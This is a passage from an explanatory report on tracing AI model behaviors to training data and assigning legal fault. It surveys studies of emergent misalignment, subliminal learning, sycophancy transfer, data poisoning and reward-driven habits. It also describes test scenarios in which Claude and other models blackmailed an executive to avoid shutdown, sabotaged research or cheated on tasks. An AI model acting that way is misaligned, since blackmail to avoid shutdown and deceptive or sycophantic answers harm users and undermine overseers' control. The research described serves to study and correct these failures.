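Schoenegger and Roth warn that people acting in bad faith could choose whichever attribution method supports their claim. In a lawsuit over the cleaning mixture, the developer might use text matching to blame the forum that hosted the joke posts. The forum's lawyers might answer with gradient scores that point to the developer's own fine-tuning examples, which taught the chatbot to sound confident. Both sides could report their results honestly and still mislead the court, because each would have chosen its method after seeing the results.

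A court could reduce this problem by having the parties agree on the question before anyone calculates a score. If the dispute is about but-for cause, the question is what would happen without the documents, which a ranking by resemblance does not measure. The parties would also have to define the behavior. A score for the exact sentence the user read may favor the post that supplied its wording, but the harm came from the advice, which the chatbot could have phrased in many ways. They would also have to decide whether to score single posts, whole forums or all the posts that recommend the mixture.

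The court would then need evidence that the method works on the model in question, or on a very similar one. As in *DataDignity*, an expert could train a copy of the model on invented documents and count how often the method finds the right ones. The number of wrong documents it ranks highly matters just as much, because the refusals in *DATE-LM* show how easily a method can implicate the wrong people. If different methods give conflicting results, the expert should have to report them all.

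Retraining the model with and without the disputed documents would be more convincing than any score. The ideal test is too expensive mainly because it requires a separate run for every item, but a lawsuit may concern only one group of documents. If they belong to a fine-tuning dataset, the expert could repeat the fine-tuning several times with and without the group and compare how often the chatbot recommends the mixture. If they belong to the pretraining data, the expert may have to use a smaller model, and the court would have to consider whether the result also holds for the larger one. In both cases, the result would be evidence about whether the documents caused the recommendation, but it wouldn't show whether anyone was at fault.

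Access may be a more immediate problem than accuracy. For most commercial models, only the developer has the data, parameters and checkpoints needed to run the best methods. The developer could privately try a dozen methods and present the one that attributes the most influence to other people's documents. To check such a claim, an expert chosen by the injured user or appointed by the court would need the same files, under a duty of confidentiality.

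## Experiments in which the cause is spread across the data

Researchers have retrained models without selected parts of their data to find the causes of several kinds of unwanted behavior. In two cases, they randomly discarded a fifth or more of the data that had produced the behavior, and the retrained model behaved just as badly.

### Emergent misalignment

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, and argued for enslaving humans. This was the first demonstration of emergent misalignment.

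Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect by training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. After training on wrong advice about cars, GPT-4o gave suggestions such as robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Training on correct advice about the same subjects did not have this effect.

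The OpenAI researchers' explanation starts with pretraining, when a model learns to imitate many kinds of speakers, including villains. They found a pattern in GPT-4o's internal activity that was strongest on quotations from morally questionable characters, and they named it the "toxic persona". In their account, fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens this pattern because such a character would plausibly give bad advice, and the model takes on the character's other habits as well. Artificially strengthening the pattern in the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and weakening it in misaligned models made harmful answers rarer. If they are right, the behavior requires both the pretraining text that taught the model the character and the fine-tuning that brought the character out.

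Wang and colleagues also mixed good and bad examples in varying proportions, keeping the total at 6,000. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, but with code it appeared only when 75% was insecure. The toxic persona was already more active at 5%, when the model still passed every test of its answers. A developer who checks only the answers could therefore miss an early sign of trouble. A few hundred good examples restored normal behavior. A company that fine-tunes a model last may therefore be able to correct the effects of an earlier supplier's data, which matters when assigning fault.

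### Removing a fifth of the bad advice

The examples in that experiment were either good or bad. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether some bad examples do more damage than others. The researchers, from the non-profit EleutherAI, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. They asked it 44 questions, ten times each, ranging from what it would do as ruler of the world to how to put out a pan of burning oil. Another language model graded the answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers counted scores below 3 as misaligned. About 45% of the answers were misaligned, whereas more than 95% had been acceptable before the fine-tuning.

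They estimated each example's influence on the misaligned answers with EK-FAC, an approximation that Grosse and colleagues had used on much larger models. They then removed 1,180 examples, a fifth of the total, and repeated the fine-tuning. Each result averages 12 training runs with different random choices. For comparison, they also used WildGuard, a harmfulness classifier, to choose which examples to remove.

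| Examples removed | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| A random fifth | Almost no change |
| The most influential fifth | About 40% |
| The least influential fifth | Almost 55% |
| The fifth that WildGuard rated most harmful | No significant change |
| The fifth that WildGuard rated least harmful | About 47% |

Removing the least influential examples made the model worse, even though they were all bad advice. They had probably diluted the effect of the more damaging examples.

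A small part of the dataset was enough to produce the behavior. Training on a random 5%, or 295 examples, led to a slightly higher misalignment rate than training on all 5,900. But the rate depended on which 5% the researchers used, reaching 60% with one selection and only 20% with another. A single pass through 1% of the examples produced little misalignment.

None of the 5,900 examples is likely to be a but-for cause, since the model would probably have become misaligned without it. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility can still give each example a number. Suppose that any 295 examples would have been enough to misalign the model, but no fewer. Then 5,605 others would have to be removed before one example became decisive, so each would have a degree of 1/5,606. But the examples aren't interchangeable, as the gap between 60% and 20% shows, so equal degrees would hide differences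 in their effects.

Paulo and colleagues found the influential examples but could not explain why they were influential. One of the most influential told a digital strategist to avoid courses, post at random on social media and hope for the best. One of the least influential recommended a beginner's course to an engineer with 14 years of experience. As in these two cases, clearly wrong and overconfident advice tended to have more influence. But the relationship was only moderate, and choosing examples by these qualities changed the misalignment rate less than choosing them by influence score.

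The ranking also depended on the model. The researchers scored the same examples with models from the OLMo, Qwen and Llama families and measured the rank correlation between the results. When they trained the same model twice with different random choices, the correlation was between 0.75 and 0.85. Between different models it was mostly between 0.3 and 0.6 for car advice. For career and educational advice it was sometimes negative, so examples that ranked high for one model tended to rank low for another. Retraining confirmed that these differences were real, since removing examples by another model's scores usually changed OLMo's behavior less than removing them by its own.

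### Blaming an example or its author

These results make it hard to blame whoever wrote any one example. Even a careful writer could not predict an example's influence, because it depends on which model is trained on it and what else is in the dataset. The context of an example can also matter as much as its content. As Paulo and colleagues note, Betley and colleagues found that models did not become misaligned if the training examples presented the insecure code as educational. Someone who wrote such code for a security course would have contributed to the harm only if somebody else removed the explanation.

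Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write the bad career advice, so the relevant human decision was to request 6,000 wrong answers. If a company had done this for a commercial model, an investigator could assess that decision without ranking any of the examples.

Models learn about villains from pretraining text that people wrote. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the sources of the harmful personas in four models. They identified internal patterns that, when strengthened, made a model misaligned, then searched a million web documents for text that activated those patterns. They found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning models on these stories did not reliably make them misaligned, but fine-tuning them on questions and answers that a language model derived from the stories did.

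This is evidence against blaming novelists for a chatbot's malice, though their work may still have contributed to it. The four models' real pretraining data are secret, so Vetter and colleagues searched a substitute collection. Briefly fine-tuning a model on stories may also affect it differently than including them among trillions of tokens of pretraining data. Still, whoever turned the stories into an assistant's answers added something the stories lacked.

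A developer's fault may be easier to establish than the influence of a single training example. In another test, Paulo and colleagues mixed good and bad career advice in equal parts, and WildGuard separated them almost perfectly. A model trained on only the fifth of the data that WildGuard rated safest did not become misaligned. If a developer could have run this inexpensive check and didn't, arguing that no single example caused the harm would do little to excuse it.

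### Tracing a trait instead of a sentence

An influence function normally explains one particular output, but a harmful trait can appear in thousands of different sentences. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, therefore replaced the output in the influence formula with a measure of the trait itself:

f(x) = v · a(x)

Here a(x) is a list of numbers describing the model's internal state as it processes text x, and v is a direction in the same space that the researchers have linked to a trait, such as being "evil". The product is large when the internal state points in that direction. The score for a training example estimates how much the example strengthened the trait, whatever words the model used to express it.

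One fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge with violent advice that also mentioned identity checks and freedom of speech. Kowal and colleagues grouped the influential training data by theme. The ordinary method ranked legal terms, tax relief and cooking highly, while Concept Influence found themes much more closely related to the harm, such as oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

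The method was tested on four datasets, each half harmless and half harmful, by removing the highest-ranked examples and retraining the model. It worked better than ordinary influence functions on all four. The harmful effect was also quite concentrated. In the insecure code dataset, a model trained on the highest-ranked examples scored about ten times as high for "evil" as one trained on the full dataset, which scored only about 1 out of 100.

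A simplified version, which only checks how strongly each example activates the direction, was about 20 times faster. It sometimes failed completely when the training data bore little resemblance to the behavior, such as when training on arithmetic mistakes made a model malicious. Investigators would most need help in these cases, because reading the data gives little indication of the harm.

The fast version did best on real post-training data. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned a model on OpenAssistant, a set of human-written conversations of which about 2–3% are toxic, and its "evil" score rose from about 0.5 to 2.3. When they used only the 5% of the data that the method ranked as safest, the score was 0.8, and the model followed instructions as well as it did after training on the full dataset. Someone still has to choose the direction that represents the trait, and the parties to a lawsuit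 could dispute that choice.

### Subliminal learning

In emergent misalignment, a reader can at least see that the training examples are bad. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) described how a behavior can pass from one model to another through data that look unrelated to it. In the usual procedure, as described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any response that contains anything except numbers and separators, and fine-tune a second model, the student, on about 10,000 of the remaining responses. The student never sees the instruction, but it becomes more likely to say cats when asked for its favorite animal. Cloud and colleagues found that misaligned behavior can also spread this way.

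The effect is strongest when the two models start from the same parameters, θ₀, and a simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the researchers fine-tune the teacher to love cats instead of instructing it to, which changes its parameters to θ₀ + δ. The small change δ affects everything the teacher writes, including its numbers. To a first approximation, it shifts the outputs on number lists by Jδ, where the matrix J describes how those outputs respond to each parameter.

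The student starts at θ₀ and learns to imitate the numbers. If training reduces the squared difference between the two models' outputs, the student's first step is ηJᵀJδ, where η is the size of the step. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is:

δᵀ(ηJᵀJδ) = η‖Jδ‖²

The right-hand side is a positive number times a squared length, so it is positive whenever the teacher's change affects the numbers at all. Training on the numbers therefore moves the student partly in the direction that made the teacher love cats. A student with other starting parameters has a different J, so its step may not overlap with δ. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues similarly, without the algebra, that the odd pattern in the numbers can lead the student to the same preference only if both models connect preferences to numbers in the same way.

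An instruction can have a similar effect without changing the teacher's parameters. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites evidence that the instruction acts much like a vector added to the teacher's internal state, and that the student learns a similar vector during fine-tuning.

A shared starting point is not strictly necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested many pairs of small, 160-million-parameter models. When teacher and student began as the same model, 97% of the students showed a stronger preference for the animal than any of the comparison students, which had learned from an ordinary teacher's numbers, and the probability of naming the animal typically rose by about 35 percentage points. When the two models had different starting parameters and a different order of pretraining data, only 19% of the students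 passed this test, and the typical rise was 0.8 points.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they fine-tuned all of a model's parameters instead of using LoRA, a method that needs less computing power and trains a small add-on. The effect also depended on the instructions used in the student's training. In one test with a preference for wolves, the student named the wolf 50% of the time when given the standard instruction used in training, but only 13% of the time without it, close to the original model's 9%. Tang and colleagues did find the effect after fine-tuning all the parameters of a much smaller model. It is therefore uncertain how often the effect occurs in commercial training.

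### Why reading the data would not reveal the trait

The lists contain nothing about cats. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number appeared at the start of a biased teacher's answers, then made new lists by drawing numbers at random with the same frequencies. These lists retained between 40% and 92% of the transfer in one family of models, and between 5% and 36% in another. Part of the cause is therefore a statistical property of the whole dataset, which cannot be found in any single list.

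In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) tried to recover the teacher's instruction from the lists. They first showed examples to a language model and had it propose instructions that might explain them. The model never named the animal in 20 attempts, and one of its proposals described a strict solver of number puzzles. They then searched for an instruction that would make the original model more likely to write those numbers. The resulting instruction named the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts.

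Full access to the training data would therefore not be enough, because an investigator would also need the model that wrote the data, or one very like it. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* describes another approach, which is to identify such traits from changes in the student's parameters, without access to the data. But an investigator who finds a trait can't assume that the teacher had it. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student sometimes picks up a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own.

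A good record of where the numbers came from would be much more useful than the numbers themselves. In these experiments, the same model could have produced harmless lists, and the only difference was the instruction to love cats. The EU's template does not require prompts, so a public summary could comply with it and still omit the one fact that explains the behavior.

### Sycophancy in ordinary preference data

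Subliminal learning is a laboratory effect, but developers can cause something similar by accident. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied why OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, often abandons a correct answer when the user objects. They asked the model 1,000 factual questions, all of which it answered correctly, and then challenged it in 11 ways, such as "Are you sure?" The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before preference training and 32% afterward.

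Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt and makes the model favor the chosen response over the rejected one. OLMo 3's developers used about 260,000 pairs. For nearly half of them, Qwen3-32B, a capable model, wrote the chosen response, and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. The developers wanted OLMo to learn the difference in quality. But Qwen3-32B was also 22.5 times as likely to give in to a user's objection, and OLMo learned that difference too.

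Blank and colleagues searched the pairs for examples of this behavior and found none. Only 4% of the pairs contained a conversation of more than one turn, and a user corrected a fact in only 11 conversations. The chosen responses agreed with users no more often than the rejected ones. When only one response in a pair accepted a user's false claim, that response was the chosen one only about 11% of the time. An annotator checking the data for flattery would have had no reason to object.

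Removing suspicious pairs did not help either. Blank and colleagues ranked the pairs with an attribution method that compares the model's internal change during preference training with the difference between the two responses in each pair. They removed up to 60,000 of the highest-ranked pairs and retrained, but the model remained as sycophantic as before. In earlier work, removing 30,000 items with the same method eliminated 63% of a different unwanted behavior, so the method can work when the cause is more concentrated. Blank and colleagues also found that 75,000 randomly chosen pairs produced the full effect, so more than 70% of the dataset could be removed without making the model less sycophantic.

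Swapping the labels did make a large difference. Training on these pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35% when Qwen3-32B's responses were the chosen ones. When the researchers kept the same prompts and responses but made the smaller model's responses the chosen ones, the rate fell to 0.6%. The choice of which model to imitate was a but-for cause, although no single pair was decisive. Across 15 models trained with different pairs of teachers, the logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' sycophancy rates accounted for about three quarters of the variation in the result.

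A public summary that named both Qwen models would be the same before and after the swap, so it would not distinguish a model that gives in a third of the time from one that almost never does. To identify the cause, an investigator would need to know which model wrote the preferred responses, and ideally how sycophantic each one was.

It is less clear whether this makes the developers careless. Earlier research had shown that larger models tend to be more sycophantic, and anyone could have measured how sycophantic the two Qwen models were. But developers had little reason to expect sycophancy to pass through such neutral-looking data before somebody demonstrated it. They have more reason now, and as a simple precaution, Blank and colleagues suggest taking the chosen and rejected responses from models that are about equally sycophantic. The evidence so far comes from one kind of test on models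 with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

### Reinforcement learning and the size of the gradient

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from responses it writes itself. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) introduced BehaviorTrace, a set of tests for whether attribution methods can find the responses that taught a model a behavior. Nautiyal trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to answer one nonsense word with another by giving a bonus to some early responses that contained the second word. The responses that received the bonus were therefore known in advance.

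Several methods seemed to find the responses that had received the bonus, which made up about 40% of those they ranked highest, compared with about 9% of a random selection. But Nautiyal also tried ranking the responses by gradient size alone, which ignores what they taught the model. This matched or beat the best targeted method in two of three training runs and did only slightly worse in the third.

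This follows from how the training works. The model writes four responses to each prompt, and training favors those that score above the group's average. If all four get the same score, the gradient is zero and the model learns nothing from them. The bonus made the scores differ, so large gradients showed when the model was learning something, but not what. Among the training steps in which the model learned from early responses, every method performed within about three percentage points of chance.

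Attempts to rank individual responses gave unstable results. Nautiyal tested one model twice, and a method that seemed to work the first time did no better than chance the second. Both tests used newly generated responses because the training logs had stored only hashes of the originals. A company that keeps such logs would have no reinforcement learning data to disclose, even if a court ordered full access.

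The rewarded responses caused the behavior, at least in an earlier, very similar setup. When Nautiyal removed them and retrained the model, the behavior became less frequent by 15 to 35 percentage points. Removing the same number of other responses had no effect. So the methods struggled even though the cause was concentrated and known. The experiment used one small model with a planted behavior, and the methods may do better or worse on larger models and on behaviors that arise naturally. Here, a description of the bonus would have explained the behavior without any ranking of responses.

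### From concentrated to diffuse causes

Researchers reported in 2025 that a small, nearly fixed number of malicious documents can plant a behavior in a model, regardless of how much other data the model is trained on. The cause of a behavior can range from being concentrated in a few documents, as in this case, to being spread across the data, as with sycophancy and subliminal learning.

| Behavior | What happened when researchers removed selected data | Where to look for the cause |
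|---|---|---|
| Planted response to a nonsense word (Nautiyal) | The behavior became clearly less frequent | The rewarded responses and the reward rule |
| Malice learned from half-harmful datasets (Kowal and colleagues) | It fell substantially | The harmful examples and whoever supplied them |
| Misalignment from uniformly bad advice (Paulo and colleagues) | It fell from about 45% to 40% | The decision to train on the dataset |
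| Sycophancy (Blank and colleagues) | No reduction, even without 60,000 pairs | The choice of models that wrote the responses |
| Preference passed on through numbers (Tang and colleagues) | They rebuilt the lists instead, and part of the effect survived | The teacher model and its instructions |

The order is approximate because the experiments used different models and removed different amounts of data. It also depends on what is counted. The cause of sycophancy is diffuse if one counts pairs of responses, but concentrated if one counts the developers' decisions. Similarly, the thousand joke posts about the cleaning mixture became a single cause when one curator had supplied them all.

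The type of behavior alone does not determine its place in the table. A chatbot might flatter its users because someone planted a few documents or because its developer trained it to imitate a sycophantic model. To distinguish these cases, an investigator could retrain the model twice, once without the items that an attribution method ranks highest and once without an equal number of randomly chosen items. A large difference between the two results points to particular items, and their suppliers may bear some responsibility. If there is no difference, the attribution method may have failed, which can happen even when the cause is concentrated. But if the behavior also appears in a model trained on a small random part of the data, searching for a single responsible document is probably hopeless, and it would be more useful to ask the developer how it produced and selected the data.

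## Two developers explain their models' behavior

In spring 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an explanation of an unwanted behavior in their own models. OpenAI traced a habit of mentioning goblins to a reward signal it had designed. Anthropic investigated why its Claude models had blackmailed people in tests, and said publicly that the behavior originally came from text on the internet. Both companies had the models, the data and the training records, which outside investigators usually lack.

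### OpenAI's goblins

ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins in its metaphors is harmless, but few model behaviors have been traced so thoroughly. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it released GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for those words to be included. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the release and "gremlin" by 52%, which OpenAI did not find especially alarming.

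The habit grew stronger with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found it concentrated in the "Nerdy" personality. ChatGPT's users could choose a personality, which gave the model standing instructions called a system prompt. Nerdy's prompt included an instruction to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, which implies about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* reports from OpenAI's chart that, between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, mentions rose by 3,881% under Nerdy, 737% under Quirky and 64% under the default personality, and fell under Efficient and Professional.

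OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying its models' use of creature words, because mentions increased from one model to the next, although a playful prompt could explain some of them. It used Codex, its coding agent, to examine responses the model had written during reinforcement learning. For each task, Codex compared responses containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses that contained neither. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the creature responses higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited. If Codex had compared responses to different tasks, this pattern might only have meant that some tasks both invited goblins and earned high scores.

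OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but it found that the mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion without the prompt. OpenAI also used some of the model's responses as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which could reinforce the habit. It found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, and suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

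OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. It also removed the reward and filtered training data that contained creature words. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had a Nerdy setting. As a stopgap, OpenAI instructed the model in Codex not to mention goblins or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant.

This is good evidence that the reward contributed to the habit, but weaker evidence that it was a but-for cause, because OpenAI does not report repeating the training without the reward. Mentions dropped after it retired Nerdy, but this is little evidence about the reward, because retiring Nerdy only stopped GPT-5.4 from receiving the Nerdy prompt. The rise in GPT-5.5 fits the theory about reused responses, though the two models may have differed in other ways. OpenAI also does not explain why the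 reward favored mentions of creatures, and it acknowledges that the habit may have started before GPT-5.1. Still, by examining the reward directly, OpenAI avoided ranking individual responses, which attribution methods did badly in Nautiyal's reinforcement learning experiment.

Responsibility is easier to settle than cause in this case. OpenAI wrote the prompt, designed the reward and reused the responses, so it is responsible whichever of these mattered most. Whether it was careless is a separate question. OpenAI says it didn't know it was rewarding mentions of creatures, and nobody would expect a company to delay a product because its model mentioned goblins too often. If the model had instead been recommending a dangerous cleaning mixture, the November check would be the most important evidence, because it shows that OpenAI noticed the rise months before it looked for the cause.

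### How far a rewarded habit spreads

Fault would also depend on whether OpenAI should have expected a habit it rewarded in one setting to appear in others. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether habits spread this way in two small open models, partly because of the goblin case. They fine-tuned a separate copy of each model for every combination of four behaviors, including mentioning goblins, and 15 system prompts, which produced 120 models. They then compared how often each model showed the behavior under its training prompt and under other prompts.

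Habits spread further when the training prompt put the model in an internal state similar to its default one. Distance from the default state correlated with how narrowly the habit stayed with its training prompt, at 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other. To test whether similarity caused the spread, Zhao and colleagues first trained a model to respond to a playful prompt much as it responded by default, then taught it sycophancy under that prompt. The gap in sycophancy between the playful prompt and the others was 5.6 percentage points, compared with 26 without the first step.

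With goblins, the gap stayed above 50 points even after the first step. This is compatible with OpenAI's findings, because a habit can grow by the same proportion everywhere and still be far more common in one setting. Zhao and colleagues taught the goblin habit with examples rather than a reward, so they reproduced only part of what happened at OpenAI.

They also found that they could limit the spread by penalizing changes in the model's behavior under a reference prompt during training. In a reinforcement learning test, a model learned to cheat on 42% to 55% of tasks, depending on the prompt. With the penalty, it cheated on at most 0.2% and still became more accurate. The paper appeared in October 2026, so it can't show that OpenAI was careless in 2025. It would be more relevant to judging a developer that ignored the risk today.

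### Claude's blackmail and two explanations

Anthropic's case began with a 2025 study of 16 leading models. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) describes the best-known test. A model has access to a fictional company's emails, which show that an executive is about to shut the model down and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96% of runs. The rate was 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. Anthropic designed the scenario to put the models under pressure and says it has not seen such blackmail in real use.

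In May 2026, Anthropic explained the behavior in posts on X, a blog post for general readers and a longer technical post. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quotes the statement on X, in which the company said it believed the behavior originally came from "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Anthropic added that its post-training at the time had made the behavior neither worse nor better.

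In the technical post *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) instead emphasize gaps in the safety training. They also considered that training meant to make Claude well-behaved might have rewarded the wrong thing, or that training for other abilities might have had a bad side effect, but they think the gaps are largely the right explanation. Nearly all of the safety training consisted of chat conversations in which Claude used no tools, whereas in the tests it read and sent emails on its own. They think Claude had learned too little about such situations, so it treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about AI characters in pretraining, most likely from science fiction.

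The two accounts are compatible. If the behavior needed both the stories and the gap in safety training, each was a but-for cause. But the statement on X points to a huge number of writers, none of whom could have prevented the blackmail, while the technical post points to Anthropic's decision to train a model to act on its own when nearly all its safety examples were conversations. As in Thompson's oil spill example, the second account makes it easier to find someone at fault.

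Kutasov and colleagues offer some direct evidence for their explanation. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved less when the AI in the scenario was called Claude than when it had another name. This suggests that the safety training was partly tied to the Claude character.

The evidence against the other two explanations is less convincing. Kutasov and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on a smaller model, and its behavior improved. They concluded from this that post-training was not the source. But they used only training tasks aimed at preventing harm, so these runs can't show whether training on other tasks, such as coding, had encouraged the blackmail.

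Other companies' models blackmailed people at similar rates, but this does not settle the matter either. The companies probably trained on many of the same stories, but they may also have used similar chat-based safety training, and all the models faced the same contrived scenario.

### Why a remedy does not prove the cause

Most of the technical post is about remedies. Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different datasets and measured how often it misbehaved in three tests, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

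| Added training data | Size | Misbehavior rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Claude declines to misbehave in similar scenarios | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with Claude explaining its ethical reasons | 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| A larger set with reasons | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Claude advises users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The ethical advice worked as well as a dataset 28 times its size, even though the user, rather than Claude, faced the dilemma. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. Claude had rewritten each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of the character and values it wants Claude to have. Without this rewriting, the misbehavior rate was 19%.

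In other experiments, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on AI-written documents in the style of pretraining data. Some discussed the constitution, and others were stories about AI characters who behave well. Training on a large set of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a smaller model, the benefits of the constitution documents persisted through reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, the post for general readers, reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this evaluation.

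These results are impressive, but training a model not to blackmail people should reduce blackmail wherever the tendency came from. Similarly, a developer could stop a chatbot from recommending the cleaning mixture by training it on safety advice, whether the chatbot had learned the recommendation from joke posts or from annotators who preferred confident answers. The success of the training would therefore not show which explanation was right.

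The online essay *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition* criticizes Anthropic on this point. Hyperstition here means the idea that writing about misaligned AI helps bring it about. In the discussion below the essay, its author suggests two other explanations that fit the same data. Claude may have imitated stories in which humans blackmail humans, such as a disgruntled employee about to lose a job, since the scenario practically invited this by mentioning the affair. Or reinforcement learning may have given Claude a weak tendency to seek power. In either case, many positive stories could have overwhelmed the original influence.

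In Anthropic's defense, the stories resembled pretraining text and changed how the model behaved even after further training, which makes it more plausible that the original pretraining text did so too. But this supports a broad claim about pretraining better than the specific claim about evil AI. Testing the specific claim would require training a model without the stories about evil AI but with the stories about human blackmailers.

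### Pretraining without text about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues had already run a similar experiment in *Alignment Pretraining* (January 2026). They compared four language models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. For one, they filtered out most text about AI, as well as text that described other intelligent non-human beings negatively. For two others, they kept this text and added AI-written documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced difficult situations and behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

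They then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. For example, an AI system might have to decide whether its successor should be loyal to its developers or to itself. The added documents covered situations from the questions based on articles, but not from those based on textbooks.

| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
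|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering comes closest to a but-for test, and it eliminated about a third of the misaligned choices on the article questions and almost half on the textbook questions. Text about AI therefore seems to influence how a model behaves. But the filter removed about 9% of the pretraining data, including neutral discussions of AI, so the result does not show how much the villains contributed. Filtering also left many misaligned choices unexplained. Some may have been little more than guesses, since a model choosing at random would make the misaligned choice half the time.

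Adding documents about misaligned AI had a small effect on the article questions and none on the others. After identical post-training, the model trained on these documents made fewer misaligned choices than the unfiltered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier to correct in post-training. If so, novels about murderous computers may have made the finished model slightly safer.

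The benefit of the positive documents lasted through post-training. With a prompt that asked the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model then chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model that had learned from positive documents. The experiment used small models, multiple-choice questions and no reinforcement learning, and Tice and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat the training with different random choices. Their results make Anthropic's explanation more plausible but do not show what caused Claude's blackmail.

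### Whether Anthropic shifted the blame

News coverage focused on the stories. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) gave that explanation in its headline but also described the technical post. Vermes's *Anthropic Says Claude Turned Evil for a Bizarre Reason* accused Anthropic of blaming "the sum output of humankind" instead of taking responsibility for its model.

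*Anthropic's focus on hyperstition* makes a more careful version of this criticism. It argues that even if stories about evil AI did cause the blackmail, Anthropic would still be at fault, because it chose to train on them and build the model. Most of the stories' writers had no idea that anyone would use their work this way. The author, who also writes critiques of AI companies, worries that the theory pressures people to stop discussing the risks of AI.

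The argument about fault is convincing. A cause in the pretraining data does not excuse the developer, which selected the data and was the only party able to correct for them. Tice and colleagues' results strengthen the argument because they show that a developer, unlike a novelist, can add positive documents late in training and still get much of the benefit. In their tests, this lowered average scores on general abilities by only 2 to 4 percentage points. But the study appeared after Anthropic had trained Claude Opus 4, so it does not prove that the company was careless at the time.

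Anthropic acknowledged its own part, conceding on X that post-training had not helped and describing the gaps frankly in its technical post. It did not ask anyone to stop writing about AI. But most people saw only the short version, which named the internet as the source and did not mention the missing safety training.

### Measuring the effect of a training stage

A more direct way to compare the contributions of pretraining and post-training is to estimate how the model would behave without one of the stages, as Zhang and colleagues do:

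effect of stage S = γ(x, θ) − γ(x, θ without S)

Here γ measures the model's behavior on an input x, such as the log-probability of a particular response, and θ is the finished model's parameters. To estimate the second term without retraining, the method takes the change that each update in the stage made to the parameters. It then calculates how later training would have enlarged or reduced that change, and how much the remaining difference affects the behavior. The stage's estimated effect is the sum of these results over all its updates.

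Suppose a model has one parameter, which is also its output and starts at 0. Each training step moves it halfway toward a target. The first stage is one step with a target of 8, which moves the output to 4. The second is one step with a target of 0, which moves it back to 2. Without the first stage, the output would have stayed at 0, so that stage's effect is +2. (The method gets the same answer by halving the first stage's change of 4, because the second stage halves any difference.) Without the second stage, the output would have been 4, so its effect is −2. The effects add up to 0, but training moved the output from 0 to 2. Stage effects are therefore not shares of the result, and a court could not use them directly to divide damages.

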